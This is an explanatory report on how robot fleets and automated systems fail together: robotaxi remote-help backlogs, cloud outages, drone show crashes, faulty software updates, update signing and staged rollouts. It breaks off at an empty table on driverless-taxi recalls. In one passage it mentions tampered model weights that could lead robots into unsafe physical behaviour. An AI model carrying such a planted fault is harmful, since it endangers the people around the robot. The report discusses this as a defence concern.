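Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. In normal conditions they answer in seconds.

A queue like this can appear suddenly. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, cars hardly wait, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. Cars waiting at junctions also slow traffic, which may cause more cars to get stuck and ask for help.

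Waymo has not published the number of requests. Even if each of 7,000 crossings had led to a request, and all of them had come between noon and 5:55 pm, the average would have been about 20 a minute. If each request took one person half a minute, ten people could have kept up. So the requests must have been heavily bunched, taken much longer than usual to answer, or reached only a few people. The last explanation is plausible because Waymo's staff may answer only the types of request they are certified for, and they also serve other cities.

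Lost connections may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the blackout disrupted mobile networks, and some cars may have lost contact with remote staff altogether. Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention lost connections. If its account is right, the cars that caused trouble were still online. Waymo says a car that loses its connection looks for a place to pull over, while a car that has asked for confirmation stays put until the answer comes. A slow answer could therefore leave a car in a worse place than a lost connection would. The backup sites for remote staff were also little help, since they guard against the loss of an office, not a surge of questions.

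City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

Waymo has since changed how it handles blackouts. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner than they did during the earlier blackout, when an hour passed between the first surge and the suspension of service. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Neither change would necessarily help in an earthquake or a flood, when the cars would need help with other problems. San Francisco asked the regulator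 to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, while Waymo saw no need for the proceeding to address the blackout.

### Amazon's warehouses in two cloud outages

Much less is known about the warehouse cases. Many of Amazon's internal systems run on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, which also rents computing to a large part of the internet. On 7 December 2021, AWS had a failure in its northern Virginia region that lasted about seven hours. CNBC reported that Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers could not scan packages or look up routes for most of the day. The Roomba vacuum cleaner app also stopped working for some owners. AWS traced the failure to an automatic attempt to add capacity, which set off a surge of connections that overloaded its internal network. The congestion also cut engineers off from the monitoring data they needed to find the fault.

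The second outage, on 20 October 2025, hit the same region and took about 15 hours to resolve. AWS explained that two automatic processes had interfered with each other and left the network address of a central database blank. Reports of idle warehouses that day come largely from workers' posts. CNBC cited Reddit posts in which employees said that internal systems were down at many sites and that managers had told some of them to wait in break rooms and loading areas.

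These accounts describe people, scanners and apps, and they do not establish what the robots did. Robots could have stood idle because their fleet manager depended on the failed region, or because the order system above it had stopped creating jobs. The difference matters for warehouse design because a fleet manager on a server in the building would prevent the first problem but not the second.

The October outage also shows that a stoppage can continue after a repair. AWS had the database working again in under three hours, but the system that manages its servers then had to renew its links with so many machines that it failed under the backlog. A robot fleet can overload its control server in the same way if every robot tries to log in again as soon as the server returns. A common precaution is to make each robot wait a random time before it reconnects.

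### What the cases have in common

| Event | What was lost | What the robots did | What slowed recovery | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Not established; possibly contact with the cloud | About 100 cars stopped, some in fast lanes | Busy help lines and removal car by car, then a four-month suspension | Rear-end collisions, no reported injuries |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Power to traffic lights, then prompt answers from remote staff | Crossed over 7,000 dark signals; 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | Backlog of requests and long waits on the hotline | Ambulance 40 minutes late; fire units and public transport blocked |
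| Amazon, December 2021 | Cloud services | Not documented | Network congestion that also hid the fault | Idle workers, late parcels |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Cloud services | Not documented | Backlog after the first repair | Idle workers, according to their posts |

In the two robotaxi cases and the second cloud outage, the disruption lasted longer because requests queued up. Passengers and dispatchers waited on the phone, cars waited for a response, and servers waited to reconnect. The operators had enough capacity for ordinary days, when requests come one at a time. Either more capacity or fewer requests would have helped. San Francisco's cars got through most junctions where the traffic lights were out because they could cross without requesting help, and a draft Chinese rule would require vehicles to cope on their own when remote help fails.

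The breakdown was more complete in Wuhan, where staff had to tow cars away. Nearly all the cars in San Francisco eventually drove on, but the documented delay to an ambulance happened there. The power cut had slowed the cars and also raised the demand for ambulances and fire engines. A company that studies only its own servers would miss this kind of shared cause, because it can slow the cars even when nothing in the fleet has broken.

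Under Waymo's remedy, cars request human help less often, so they spend less time blocking junctions but also cross more of them without a person checking their decisions. This is probably a good trade at dark traffic lights, where the cars had already managed thousands of crossings. It is harder to justify in situations the cars have seldom met, which are also where they are most likely to request help.

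## When a working controller sends the wrong plan

A heartbeat can reveal a dead server or a broken link but not a mistake in the plan, because every message still arrives on time and every robot still follows its instructions. The plan may contain an error, such as a route that starts in the wrong place, or it may be correct but based on a false assumption, such as that the wind will be light.

A detour that works for one robot can fail when a whole group takes it together. In a mild case on 31 August 2026, several delivery robots run by the company Coco bunched together on a Chicago pavement as they left their station for the day. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them all reroute at once, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company apologised for the inconvenience but did not specify whether the error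 lay in software or in how staff had sent the robots out. There were no reports of injuries.

Drone light shows are much better evidence, because one ground computer commands hundreds of small aircraft and official investigators have examined two shows that went wrong. In Orlando, about 48 of 500 drones came down, and one of them seriously injured a child. In Melbourne, 427 of 500 ended up in a harbour, but nobody was hurt.

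### How a show gets into the air

Designers write a list of timed positions and light colours for each drone. The crew uploads the lists before launch, and each drone follows its own list independently. The Melbourne drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so preventing collisions depended on each drone being in the right place at the right time.

The crew fits a show to a site by setting its centre, heading and height on the ground computer. A mistake in any of these puts every drone in the wrong place. The crew also draws a geofence, a virtual boundary that each drone stores. A Melbourne drone that crossed its geofence would automatically turn back, and if it stayed outside, its motors would shut down.

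### Orlando, 21 December 2024

Sky Elements launched its Christmas show at about 18:30 from a small peninsula in Lake Eola, in clear weather and light wind. The drones weighed about a kilogram each. Shortly before the show, about five were not accepting launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, got all 500 drones onto the network with about five minutes to go, and restarted the entire fleet. Every drone then showed green except two, which the crew removed, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

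A green status evidently did not mean that a drone had the right flight path. The layers of drones rose unevenly, and some collided and fell as they moved into their first picture. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reported that he needed open-heart surgery.

The preliminary report found that the crew had never sent the launch file containing the final flight paths and that the show's centre was misaligned. The final report, summarised in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), named the pilot's failure to place the centre over the actual launch site as the probable cause. Someone had entered the centre about 5 metres from the intended spot, which led the software to assign drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. The software may match each drone to the nearest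 planned starting point. If so, a 5-metre offset would give many drones a neighbour's path.

When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. The other two may have been the pair that the crew removed, in which case the incomplete update did no harm.

The crew had also entered the heading wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A 7-degree rotation shifts each point by about 12% of its distance from the pivot, so an error that is barely noticeable at the launch site can be large where the audience stands. If the rotation alone caused the 18-metre shift, the drones that moved that far were nearly 150 metres from the pivot.

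According to the NTSB, the geofence was set to 5 metres, while the company's standard was 1 metre. The figure is a buffer, presumably the distance a drone may stray outside the planned area before the fence takes effect, so the larger number is less safe. Sky Elements had cut its standard from 5 metres to 1 only 12 days earlier, and the pilot had not updated the laptop. This error reduced the safety margin by about 4 metres, much less than the rotation did.

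None of these settings was hard to check, but Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify them. The company has since added setup time, more pilot training and a check by the chief pilot or a second-in-command before each launch.

### Melbourne Docklands, 14 July 2023

The Melbourne crew confirmed that all 500 drones had received the show's flight plan. The plan failed because the drones could not fly it in that evening's wind. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), reconstructs the flight from a recording of the ground computer's screen.

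The drones had a wind limit of 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 at ground level, and the pilot pointed out that conditions higher up were unknown. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to find out, but the checklists did not mention this option and the pilot did not know about it.

The pilot was also short of time. A boat's mast stood in the drones' path, so the pilot had to raise the show, a change the pilot had never made before. With a colleague's help by phone, this took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although the ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the process would have needed about five. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, the client wanted an answer, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The copilot, who outranked the pilot in the company, repeatedly judged the conditions suitable.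 The pilot launched the show after answering "terrified" to the last item on the checklist, a question about the pilot's confidence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:25 | The wind reading on the screen reaches the 8 m/s limit |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts moving from the launch site towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the swarm to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
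| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The wind reading was in the top right corner of the screen throughout. The software calculated it from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, but gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. A new software version had added the reading, but the operator provided no formal training on that version, and neither pilot knew the reading existed. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the figure. But the ATSB did not list the missing alert as a contributing factor, because it could not determine whether an alert would have made the crew understand a reading they had never noticed.

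As the swarm moved out, the wind rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. Up to 397 drones were out of position at once, and drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones. The hold command arrived at about the time the wind peaked. According to the manufacturer's analysis, the drones switched to hold mode but sank because their motors, even at full power, could not keep them both in place and in the air. Most still showed hold mode when contact ended, which suggests that the descent caused the loss of contact rather than the reverse.

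Investigators also considered sabotage. They ruled out false satellite signals and found that every command in the recording came from the pilot or the drones' own programming.

### What the onboard protections did

The Melbourne drones' protections partly worked. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, which should have turned them back or shut off their motors. The surviving data cannot show whether any came down outside the area the crew had cleared of people. When one drone flew away, the copilot took manual control and switched off its motors on the pilot's order. Seventy-three drones avoided the water.

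The cleared area was too small. The operator's rules required 70 metres for a show at the maximum permitted height, but the ATSB estimated that the actual margin to a jetty open to the public was 47 to 54 metres. The rules were also based on wind within the drones' limit, and at twice that limit the drones would have needed more than 100 metres. The wind that was too strong for the motors therefore also made the safety margin inadequate, a common-cause failure of a machine and its protection. Nobody was hurt, partly because most drones fell into a closed harbour.

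The Orlando geofence had a similar weakness. Its position depended on the heading the crew had entered, so when the show turned 7 degrees towards the audience, the fence turned with it. A boundary stored on each drone can contain a drone that strays from the plan, but it gives much less protection when the crew has put the boundary in the wrong place. It is unclear whether the fence shut off the motors of the drone that hit the boy.

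Even a correctly placed geofence may not stop a drone from landing outside the cleared area. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) examined a show of 540 Orlando-type drones in which one climbed out of formation to 196 metres. The plan was sound, but vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimate of its height. Its motors cut out automatically once it was outside the geofence, as designed, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the area the operator had kept clear.

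### Checks that would have caught the errors

| Check | Orlando | Melbourne | Support from the investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot confirms that it holds the current plan | Would have exposed the incomplete update and any unsent file | The crew did this, and all 500 passed | NTSB criticised the lack of cross-checks |
| A second person compares the plan with the site | Would have exposed the centre, heading and fence errors | A colleague helped to move the show but accepted a breach of the height limit | NTSB criticised its absence, and the operator has added it |
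| Software refuses to continue outside set limits | Could have rejected a non-standard fence | Could have stopped the swarm before it left the launch site | ATSB recommended an alert, which is a weaker measure |
| A small group flies first | Would probably have shown the misplaced centre | Would very likely have met the same wind | ATSB supports it, and the operator has added wind test flights |
| The crew has a tested way to abort | The pilot judged it safer to continue | The hold command failed | Neither investigation is known to have asked for it |

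Software can make the first check automatically. It computes a fingerprint of each robot's instructions, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Each robot sends back the fingerprint of the instructions it holds, and the software blocks the launch if any do not match. The check has to run after the last edit and the last restart, or it may confirm a plan that the crew has since replaced.

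Comparing fingerprints would not have revealed the rotation in Orlando, because every drone would have held the same wrong heading. Finding that kind of error requires comparing the plan with the physical site. The Melbourne drones measured their positions to within centimetres. With similar accuracy in Orlando, software could have compared each drone's position on the ground with its planned starting point and found the 5-metre offset before take-off. The heading is best checked against a fixed point far from the launch site, such as the front row of the audience, because a small error in angle produces a larger error in position at a distance.

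A second person helps only if that person is willing to object. In Melbourne the pilot noticed that the altered show would exceed the permitted height of 120 metres. The colleague on the phone replied that nearby buildings were taller, and the show went ahead with a planned maximum of 126 metres.

That is a reason to let software block a show, since a client's deadline can't change a fixed limit. But the Melbourne software could calculate the wind only when at least one drone was active and connected, so blocking the show because of wind would have required a test drone or a pause after take-off. The swarm spent most of its first minute stacked above the launch site, and in that time 123 drones reported errors, mostly for being out of position. A rule that stopped the show if, say, a tenth of the drones were out of position would have caught the problem there. The ATSB asked the manufacturer,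 Damoda, only for an active alert. Damoda replied that this was technically possible and under discussion, but made no commitment. The operator has added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue.

Testing a plan on a small group of robots catches some errors and misses others. The night before the Melbourne show, the crew set out ten drones for a trial, but the wind was above the limit, so they only let the drones hover at 10 metres. They still found that the programmed launch location was wrong, an error much like the one that caused the Orlando accident. But the trial could not show what the wind would be the next evening, and the crew changed the flight path afterwards. A small group can also miss errors that appear only in large numbers. Ten drones spread across a launch grid might cross paths without colliding, and two delivery robots sent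 on the same bad detour would not block a pavement.

### Why a whole fleet is hard to stop

The two pilots made opposite decisions once drones began to collide. The Orlando pilot considered how to pause the show, how to recover the drones already in the air, and their flight paths, and decided that letting the show finish was safest. The roughly 450 remaining drones completed it without further trouble. The Melbourne pilot ordered a hold and lost most of the fleet. These outcomes don't show that continuing is the better policy, because the Orlando drones were flying in light wind and the Melbourne drones would probably have come down under any command.

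Each way of stopping has a drawback. A drone that holds its position has to keep flying, unlike a stopped cart. If all the drones return at once, their paths cross, and the ATSB report describes multiple collisions as likely for drones of this type. If they land on the spot, they come down on whatever is below, and if their motors are cut, they fall onto it faster. The Melbourne pilot tried to bring back the drones with the worst errors one by one. The first mass loss of contact came 42 seconds after the successful hold command, so at five seconds a drone the pilot could have recalled about eight.

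A stop command that reaches drones at different times, or misses some of them, may be worse than no command. A drone moving at 3 metres per second crosses a 1.5-metre gap in half a second, so if it stops half a second after its neighbour, it can close that gap. Drones that never receive the command keep flying their timed routes through drones that have stopped. In Melbourne, seven drones were still attempting to perform the show after contact with most of the swarm had been lost.

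A workable abort therefore needs its own flight plan, with a safe path for each drone from each stage of the show, and the crew has to rehearse it with a full fleet. It also needs a deadline, because conditions bad enough to require an abort can also prevent one. In Melbourne the best opportunity to abort was in the 46 seconds after the wind reading reached the limit, while the swarm was still above its launch site. Wind readings in that period were roughly 8 to 10 metres per second, about half the wind speed the drones faced when the hold command reached them.

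## When a software update carries a fault to the whole fleet

A faulty update affects every robot that installs it until someone replaces it, so it can cause trouble for longer than a bad flight plan, which lasts for one show. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to a limited group of drivers who were trying out its most advanced driver assistance. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, two chips in the car's computer could lose contact with each other when the car woke from a parked mode in which one chip sleeps. The networks that interpret camera images then ran irregularly and sometimes assigned other vehicles a negative speed, which could trigger the warnings and the brakes.

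Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars had it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but its response to the false alarms left some drivers temporarily without automatic emergency braking.

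### From the build server to the robot

An over-the-air update starts on a build server, which turns source code into a file the robot's computer can run. Any programming errors are already in the code by then, and the build can add others, for example by combining parts from mismatched versions. The maker then tests the file, usually in simulation and on a few real machines. A test that always starts with a freshly switched-on car could easily miss a fault like Tesla's, which appeared only after the car woke from a particular sleep mode.

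Next, the maker signs the file by attaching a code computed from the file and a secret key. The robot downloads the file and checks the signature to confirm that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since. Some products skip this check. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists base stations for robot vacuums that did not validate their updates.

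A power cut during installation can leave a file half written. Some of the robot's computers may also end up with versions that do not work together. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) describes an update that covered 24,238 Jeep Wrangler hybrids. The faulty software ran the unit that handles the car's wireless link. Incomplete communication between this unit and the hybrid controller could make the controller reset, and the car could then lose drive power on the road. Testing the wireless unit alone would probably have missed the fault.

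After installation the robot restarts, ideally while parked and unloaded, and runs a health check. A simple check confirms that the program has started, the sensors respond and the server is reachable. Tesla's faulty version would probably have passed such a check. A health check can also fail without anyone noticing. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), a record from the US medical device regulator, concerns 219 surgical robots. A diagnostic test was supposed to find bent drive screws in their instrument arms, but a software error kept it from alerting technicians when an arm failed, so those arms stayed in clinical use.

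### Settings files and model weights

The best-documented update failure affected Windows computers, not robots. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty settings file for its security program, which watches computers for signs of attack. The file crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

The file contained patterns for the program to compare with activity on the computer. Its format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch for months because all 12 automated test cases and the first sets of patterns released had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. On 19 July, the company released a new set with a specific criterion in that field. The program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and because part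 of it runs in the core of the operating system, its failure crashed Windows too. The file had passed validation before release because the validator was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike released program code much more carefully than settings. New code went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that settings files skipped these stages and went out after the validator's check, because the company wanted to respond quickly to new threats. A customer who had kept an older version of the program could still receive the faulty file.

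CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed at every restart before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online. If a faulty update left a fleet of robots unable to start, staff would also have to repair them by hand, and some of the robots might be stuck in corridors or on roads.

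CrowdStrike's second report still describes the file as "configuration data; it is not code". That is technically correct but a poor reason to test the file less, because a setting can make a program take a path through its code that no earlier test has reached. In a warehouse, settings include maps, speed limits and battery thresholds, which change often and differ from one building to the next. Testing every combination on real robots would be slow, and a technician who changes one number may not think of it as a software release.

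Model weights are also harder to test than code, which a programmer can read line by line. Retraining can change nearly all of a model's millions of weights, and nobody can review them one by one. Developers instead score the new model on a set of test scenes, but its average score can rise even if it now misreads a rare scene that the old model handled correctly. The evidence that companies skip tests is weaker for weights than for settings. CrowdStrike, for example, shipped its machine-learning models with the program code and put them through the full testing process. Developers will probably be more tempted to skip steps as fleets learn from their own work and new weights go out more often.

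### What a test group can reveal

A staged rollout pauses after each group of robots so that staff can look for faults before the next, larger group gets the update. CrowdStrike introduced this for its settings files after the failure. How much the first stage can reveal depends on how often the fault appears. Let *p* be the chance that one robot shows the fault in one hour, and *h* the number of robot-hours in the trial. The chance that the fault never appears is (1 − *p*)^*h*, so the chance that it appears at least once is

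1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*

Suppose an update carries a fault that appears once in 10,000 robot-hours on average. If 50 robots run the new version for a day, they complete 1,200 robot-hours and have an 11% chance of revealing the fault. Once the update reaches a fleet of 10,000 robots, the fault appears about once an hour. A trial needs about 30,000 robot-hours for a 95% chance of revealing it, which takes 50 robots 25 days or 1,250 robots one day.

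| Chance of the fault per robot-hour | Chance that 50 robots show it in 24 hours | Robot-hours needed for a 95% chance | Time this takes 50 robots | How often a fleet of 10,000 meets the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 6 hours | 100 times an hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 3,000 | 2.5 days | 10 times an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 30,000 | 25 days | once an hour |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2% | 300,000 | 8 months | every 10 hours |

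The number of robot-hours needed is always about 3/*p*. CrowdStrike's fault was far more common than any in the table, because a computer crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of activity. A few test machines would probably have revealed it within minutes. Staged rollout is therefore a quick and very effective way to catch faults that hit nearly every machine, but a small first group can easily miss rare ones. How rare a fault must be for an operator to accept it depends on its consequences. In a fleet of 10,000, one extra stopped cart an hour is a minor problem, but one dropped load an hour is unacceptable.

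The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs in the trial, but someone also has to recognise it. In the earlier example, each robot stopped about once in 1,000 hours for ordinary reasons. Over 30,000 robot-hours, there would be about 30 ordinary stops, and the new fault would add three. The number of ordinary stops varies by five or six between trials by chance alone, so staff could not detect the fault from the total. They would have to examine individual stops and notice that three had a new cause.

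Car makers have differed a lot in how quickly they noticed a fault. The Jeep update went out on Friday 10 October 2025, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, and owners soon reported sudden power losses while driving. FCA US later found customer records dating from that day, but it opened its investigation only on the following Tuesday, the day the regulator called to report more than 200 complaints. The company knew of no accidents or injuries. Tesla also released its update just before or during a weekend, and was investigating by Sunday.

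Some faults need conditions that a trial may never produce. Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) covers 11,469 hybrid and electric cars with faulty brake software. If a driver coasted downhill for at least a minute and a half without touching the brake pedal, in a mode that slows the car through its motor, pressing the pedal could then produce no braking. Volvo received its first report on 13 May 2025 and did not reproduce the fault until 11 June. It knew of three accidents, none with injuries. A test group on flat roads could have driven for years without triggering this fault, so the number of robot-hours in a trial matters less than whether they include the right conditions. For the same reason, fifty robots in one warehouse make a weaker trial than ten in each of five buildings. Adding robots would not help reveal a fault that appears only on a certain date.

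Owners of Wyze robot vacuums reported two such faults, although forum posts cannot show how common they were. In *Wyze App 2.24 Beta Test; Wyze Robot Vacuum Firmware Beta Test 8/18/2021* (2021), volunteers reported that a trial version had left some vacuums unusable, and Wyze withdrew it. Owners in the thread *Firmware update from 1.6.113 to 1.6.199 bricked my vacuum?!* described the same failure after a later release. The recorded cases in hospitals are small. RegDataLab's *Z-1428-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026) lists 12 da Vinci 5 surgical consoles on which a software release could make interface content disappear from a monitor.

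There is no well-documented case of an update stopping a warehouse fleet. The grocer Ocado, which uses robots to pick orders, cancelled many deliveries in March 2025, but Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Customers fume as Ocado once again cancels grocery delivery orders* reported only unexplained "operation issues". US car makers must file a dated account of each safety defect, but warehouse operators can usually keep the cause of a stoppage private, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that warehouse updates go well.

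### Returning to the old version

Many devices keep two copies of their system software in separate parts of their storage, called partitions. A robot set up this way runs from one partition while it writes the update to the other, so a power cut during installation leaves the working copy intact. It then restarts from the new copy. If the new copy fails to start several times in a row, or fails its health check, a small start-up program switches back to the old one. This automatic rollback works without a technician or a connection to the server.

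Dual partitions work best against faults that appear at start-up. If a fault appears three days later, the maker has to recognise it and order a rollback, and the robots must still be working well enough to receive the order. Settings and maps are often stored outside both partitions so that the robot keeps them when its software changes. A bad settings file therefore remains after the robot switches back, and may make the old version fail too. Smaller computers, such as those that run the motors or the battery, may have room for only one copy of their software.

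Rolling back the update fixed the Jeeps. The Drive noted that this was also safe, because the update had contained no critical fixes. If an update closes a security hole, rolling it back reopens the hole. An intruder could exploit this by making robots install an old version that has a known flaw but a valid signature. Makers guard against this by having each robot refuse any version below a stored minimum. But if they raise that minimum before the new version has been shown to work, the robot can no longer return to the old one.

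Without a rollback, repairs take longer. After a 2021 update disrupted the navigation of some Roomba vacuums, The Verge's *iRobot says it'll be a few weeks until it can clean up* reported that iRobot would need several weeks to distribute another update. The worst outcome is a device that can no longer receive updates. Ars Technica's *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements* reported that Philips had to replace some Hue Bridge Pro units, which control smart lights, after a faulty update disabled them in 2026. Posting a small box to a customer is fairly easy, but a 500-kilogram warehouse robot would need a visit from a technician.

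### Splitting the signing keys

If a maker signs every update with a single key, anyone who steals that key can send software to the whole fleet, which may include every robot the maker has sold. The Update Framework, a design that security researchers published in 2010, reduces this risk by splitting signing authority among several keys with different powers.

The maker can keep the key that approves software files offline, because it needs that key only for a new release. Another key confirms which list of files is current. This key has to be on a server because its confirmations expire quickly and must be renewed. An intruder who steals the server's key can hide a new update from the robots for a while but cannot make them accept a forged one. Root keys, also kept offline, can replace any of the others after a theft. The maker can require several people to sign together, say three out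 of five, so that one stolen key is not enough.

Uptane adapts the design to vehicles, which contain many small computers that need matching software. It uses two separate sets of signed information. One lists every file the maker has approved and is signed with keys kept offline. The other specifies which of those files a particular car should install and is signed with an online key, because the choice differs from car to car. The car installs a file only if both sets agree, so a thief with the online key can choose only among files the maker has approved. That is a large improvement, though the thief could still choose incompatible files, which is roughly what happened by accident in the Jeeps.

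None of this protects a fleet from a mistake that the maker has signed. Tesla's faulty version was genuine, so even an ideal signing system would have delivered it intact to every car. Signing also doesn't help if an intruder changes the software before the maker signs it. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in robots that run large AI models, describes how a tampered set of weights could eventually lead to unsafe physical behaviour. If a maker downloads such weights from elsewhere and signs them, its robots will accept them.

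A maker could give its test team one of the keys required to sign an update, and the team would sign only after a trial. This would stop a hurried engineer from skipping the trial. CrowdStrike's process allowed settings files to go out without one. A fault that the trial missed would still reach the fleet.

### When a repair cannot wait

Waiting 25 days for a test group makes sense for a new feature, but not always for a repair. Husqvarna's *Important safety information regarding Automower® 435X AWD & Automower® 535 AWD* warns that batteries in these two robot mower models could degrade and catch fire. It reports five fires and no injuries, and the remedy is two mandatory software updates. Robots can also be dangerous because their software is out of date. The FDA describes da Vinci 5 displays, built with outdated firmware, that could go blank during surgery while the instruments remained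 active.

The conflict is sharpest with security flaws, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the maker repaired. They may therefore learn from the first stage of a rollout how to attack the robots still waiting for the update. *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* (Hollister, 2026) described thousands of bladed mowers that a hacker could easily hijack. Yarbo's updates made the problem worse by restoring a password that the machines shared.

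When an update repairs a security flaw, the maker can roughly compare the risk of releasing a faulty update with the risk of an attack during a trial. Suppose one update in 50 has a serious fault, a 25-day trial would catch it, and an attack would do about as much harm as the fault. Sending the update to everyone at once then carries a 2% risk. If the chance of an attack on the unrepaired fleet is 1% a day, waiting 25 days carries a 22% risk, so the maker should hurry. If the chance is 0.01% a day, waiting carries a risk of about 0.25%, and the trial is the better choice. The two risks are equal at about 0.08% a day. In practice the maker has to guess all of these numbers, but it usually has some idea whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw.

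A maker can also run a trial much shorter than 25 days. If 50 robots run an urgent repair for one hour, they have a 95% chance of revealing any fault that hits at least one robot in 17 each hour. Almost no attack is so urgent that saving an hour matters more than this check. Even CrowdStrike, which had good reasons for speed, would have been delayed less by a one-hour trial than the 78 minutes it spent distributing the faulty file. A maker can also leave new features out of the repair, since every additional change is another possible source of faults.

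Temporary measures can allow time for a longer trial of a repair. FCA US stopped the power losses with a change on its servers while it worked on a final remedy, and Volvo told owners to turn off the driving mode that led to the brake failure. If one type of command is faulty, a warehouse operator could block it at the message broker while a few robots test the repair. The fleet would lose a function for some days but would not have to run untested software.

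A repair also takes time to reach the last machines. Tesla needed four days to get its correction into 99.8% of the affected cars. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that about 1,000 Volvos, nearly a tenth of those recalled, still lacked the brake repair on 15 July 2025, a month after the recall began. Automatic installation would shorten that delay, but owners could no longer hold back a bad update. Since its failure, CrowdStrike has instead let customers decide when and where they receive new settings files. Waiting a day gives a customer more protection against a faulty file but less protection against new attacks during that day.

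## When every robot runs the same learned model

Restoring old software helps if an update introduced the fault, but not if the model has misread a certain kind of scene since the maker first trained it. Any other robot with that model is likely to misread the scene too.

A maker can give many robots one trained model by copying its weights onto each machine, which then makes decisions from its own cameras. The maker can also keep the model on a server that receives the robots' reports and sends back plans. The choice depends partly on the model's job. Gong and colleagues distinguish a planning module, which breaks an instruction into steps, from a policy module, which turns the current step and the latest observations into an action. Language models usually do the planning, while vision-language-action models do both jobs. The policy usually runs on the robot, because an arm closing on a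 cup needs new commands many times a second.

Robots that each run a copy of the same model still depend on a centre to train it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud layer that links a fleet to shared models through data collection, training and over-the-air updates.

Robots that run their own copies of the model can keep planning when they lose their connection, but robots that rely on a cloud planner cannot. Each robot with its own copy makes a given mistake only when it meets the scene that causes it, so the failures may come weeks apart, whereas a cloud planner that directs many robots can send them all a bad plan at once.

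### Why an average score hides shared failures

Two robots with the same weights compute the same output from the same input, apart from any randomness the developers built in. Their inputs are never quite identical, because one robot arrives from a slightly different angle or a minute later. The worse the model handles a scene, the less likely these small differences are to keep the second robot from making the same mistake.

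Suppose a model fails in 20% of its tests. If the risk is 20% in every scene, two robots that attempt the same scene both fail 4% of the time, and ten robots all fail about once in ten million attempts. If the model instead always fails in a fifth of scenes and never in the rest, all the robots fail together 20% of the time, whether there are two or ten. More generally, let *q* be the chance that the model fails in a particular scene. If the copies fail independently within each scene, the chance that *n* copies all fail is the average of *q*ⁿ over all scenes. The test score gives only the average of *q*, which is 20% in both examples.

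Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. To find out where a model falls, a buyer could ask the maker to run each test scene ten times with small variations and report how many scenes the model failed nearly every time.

### Recalls of driverless taxis

The best field evidence comes from recalls of driverless taxis. In each recall, the whole group of cars had the same defect, though the reports do not show how much of the faulty behaviour came from learned models rather than hand-written rules.

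| Situation | Vehicles recalled | Events described | Reported harm | Dates of the software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
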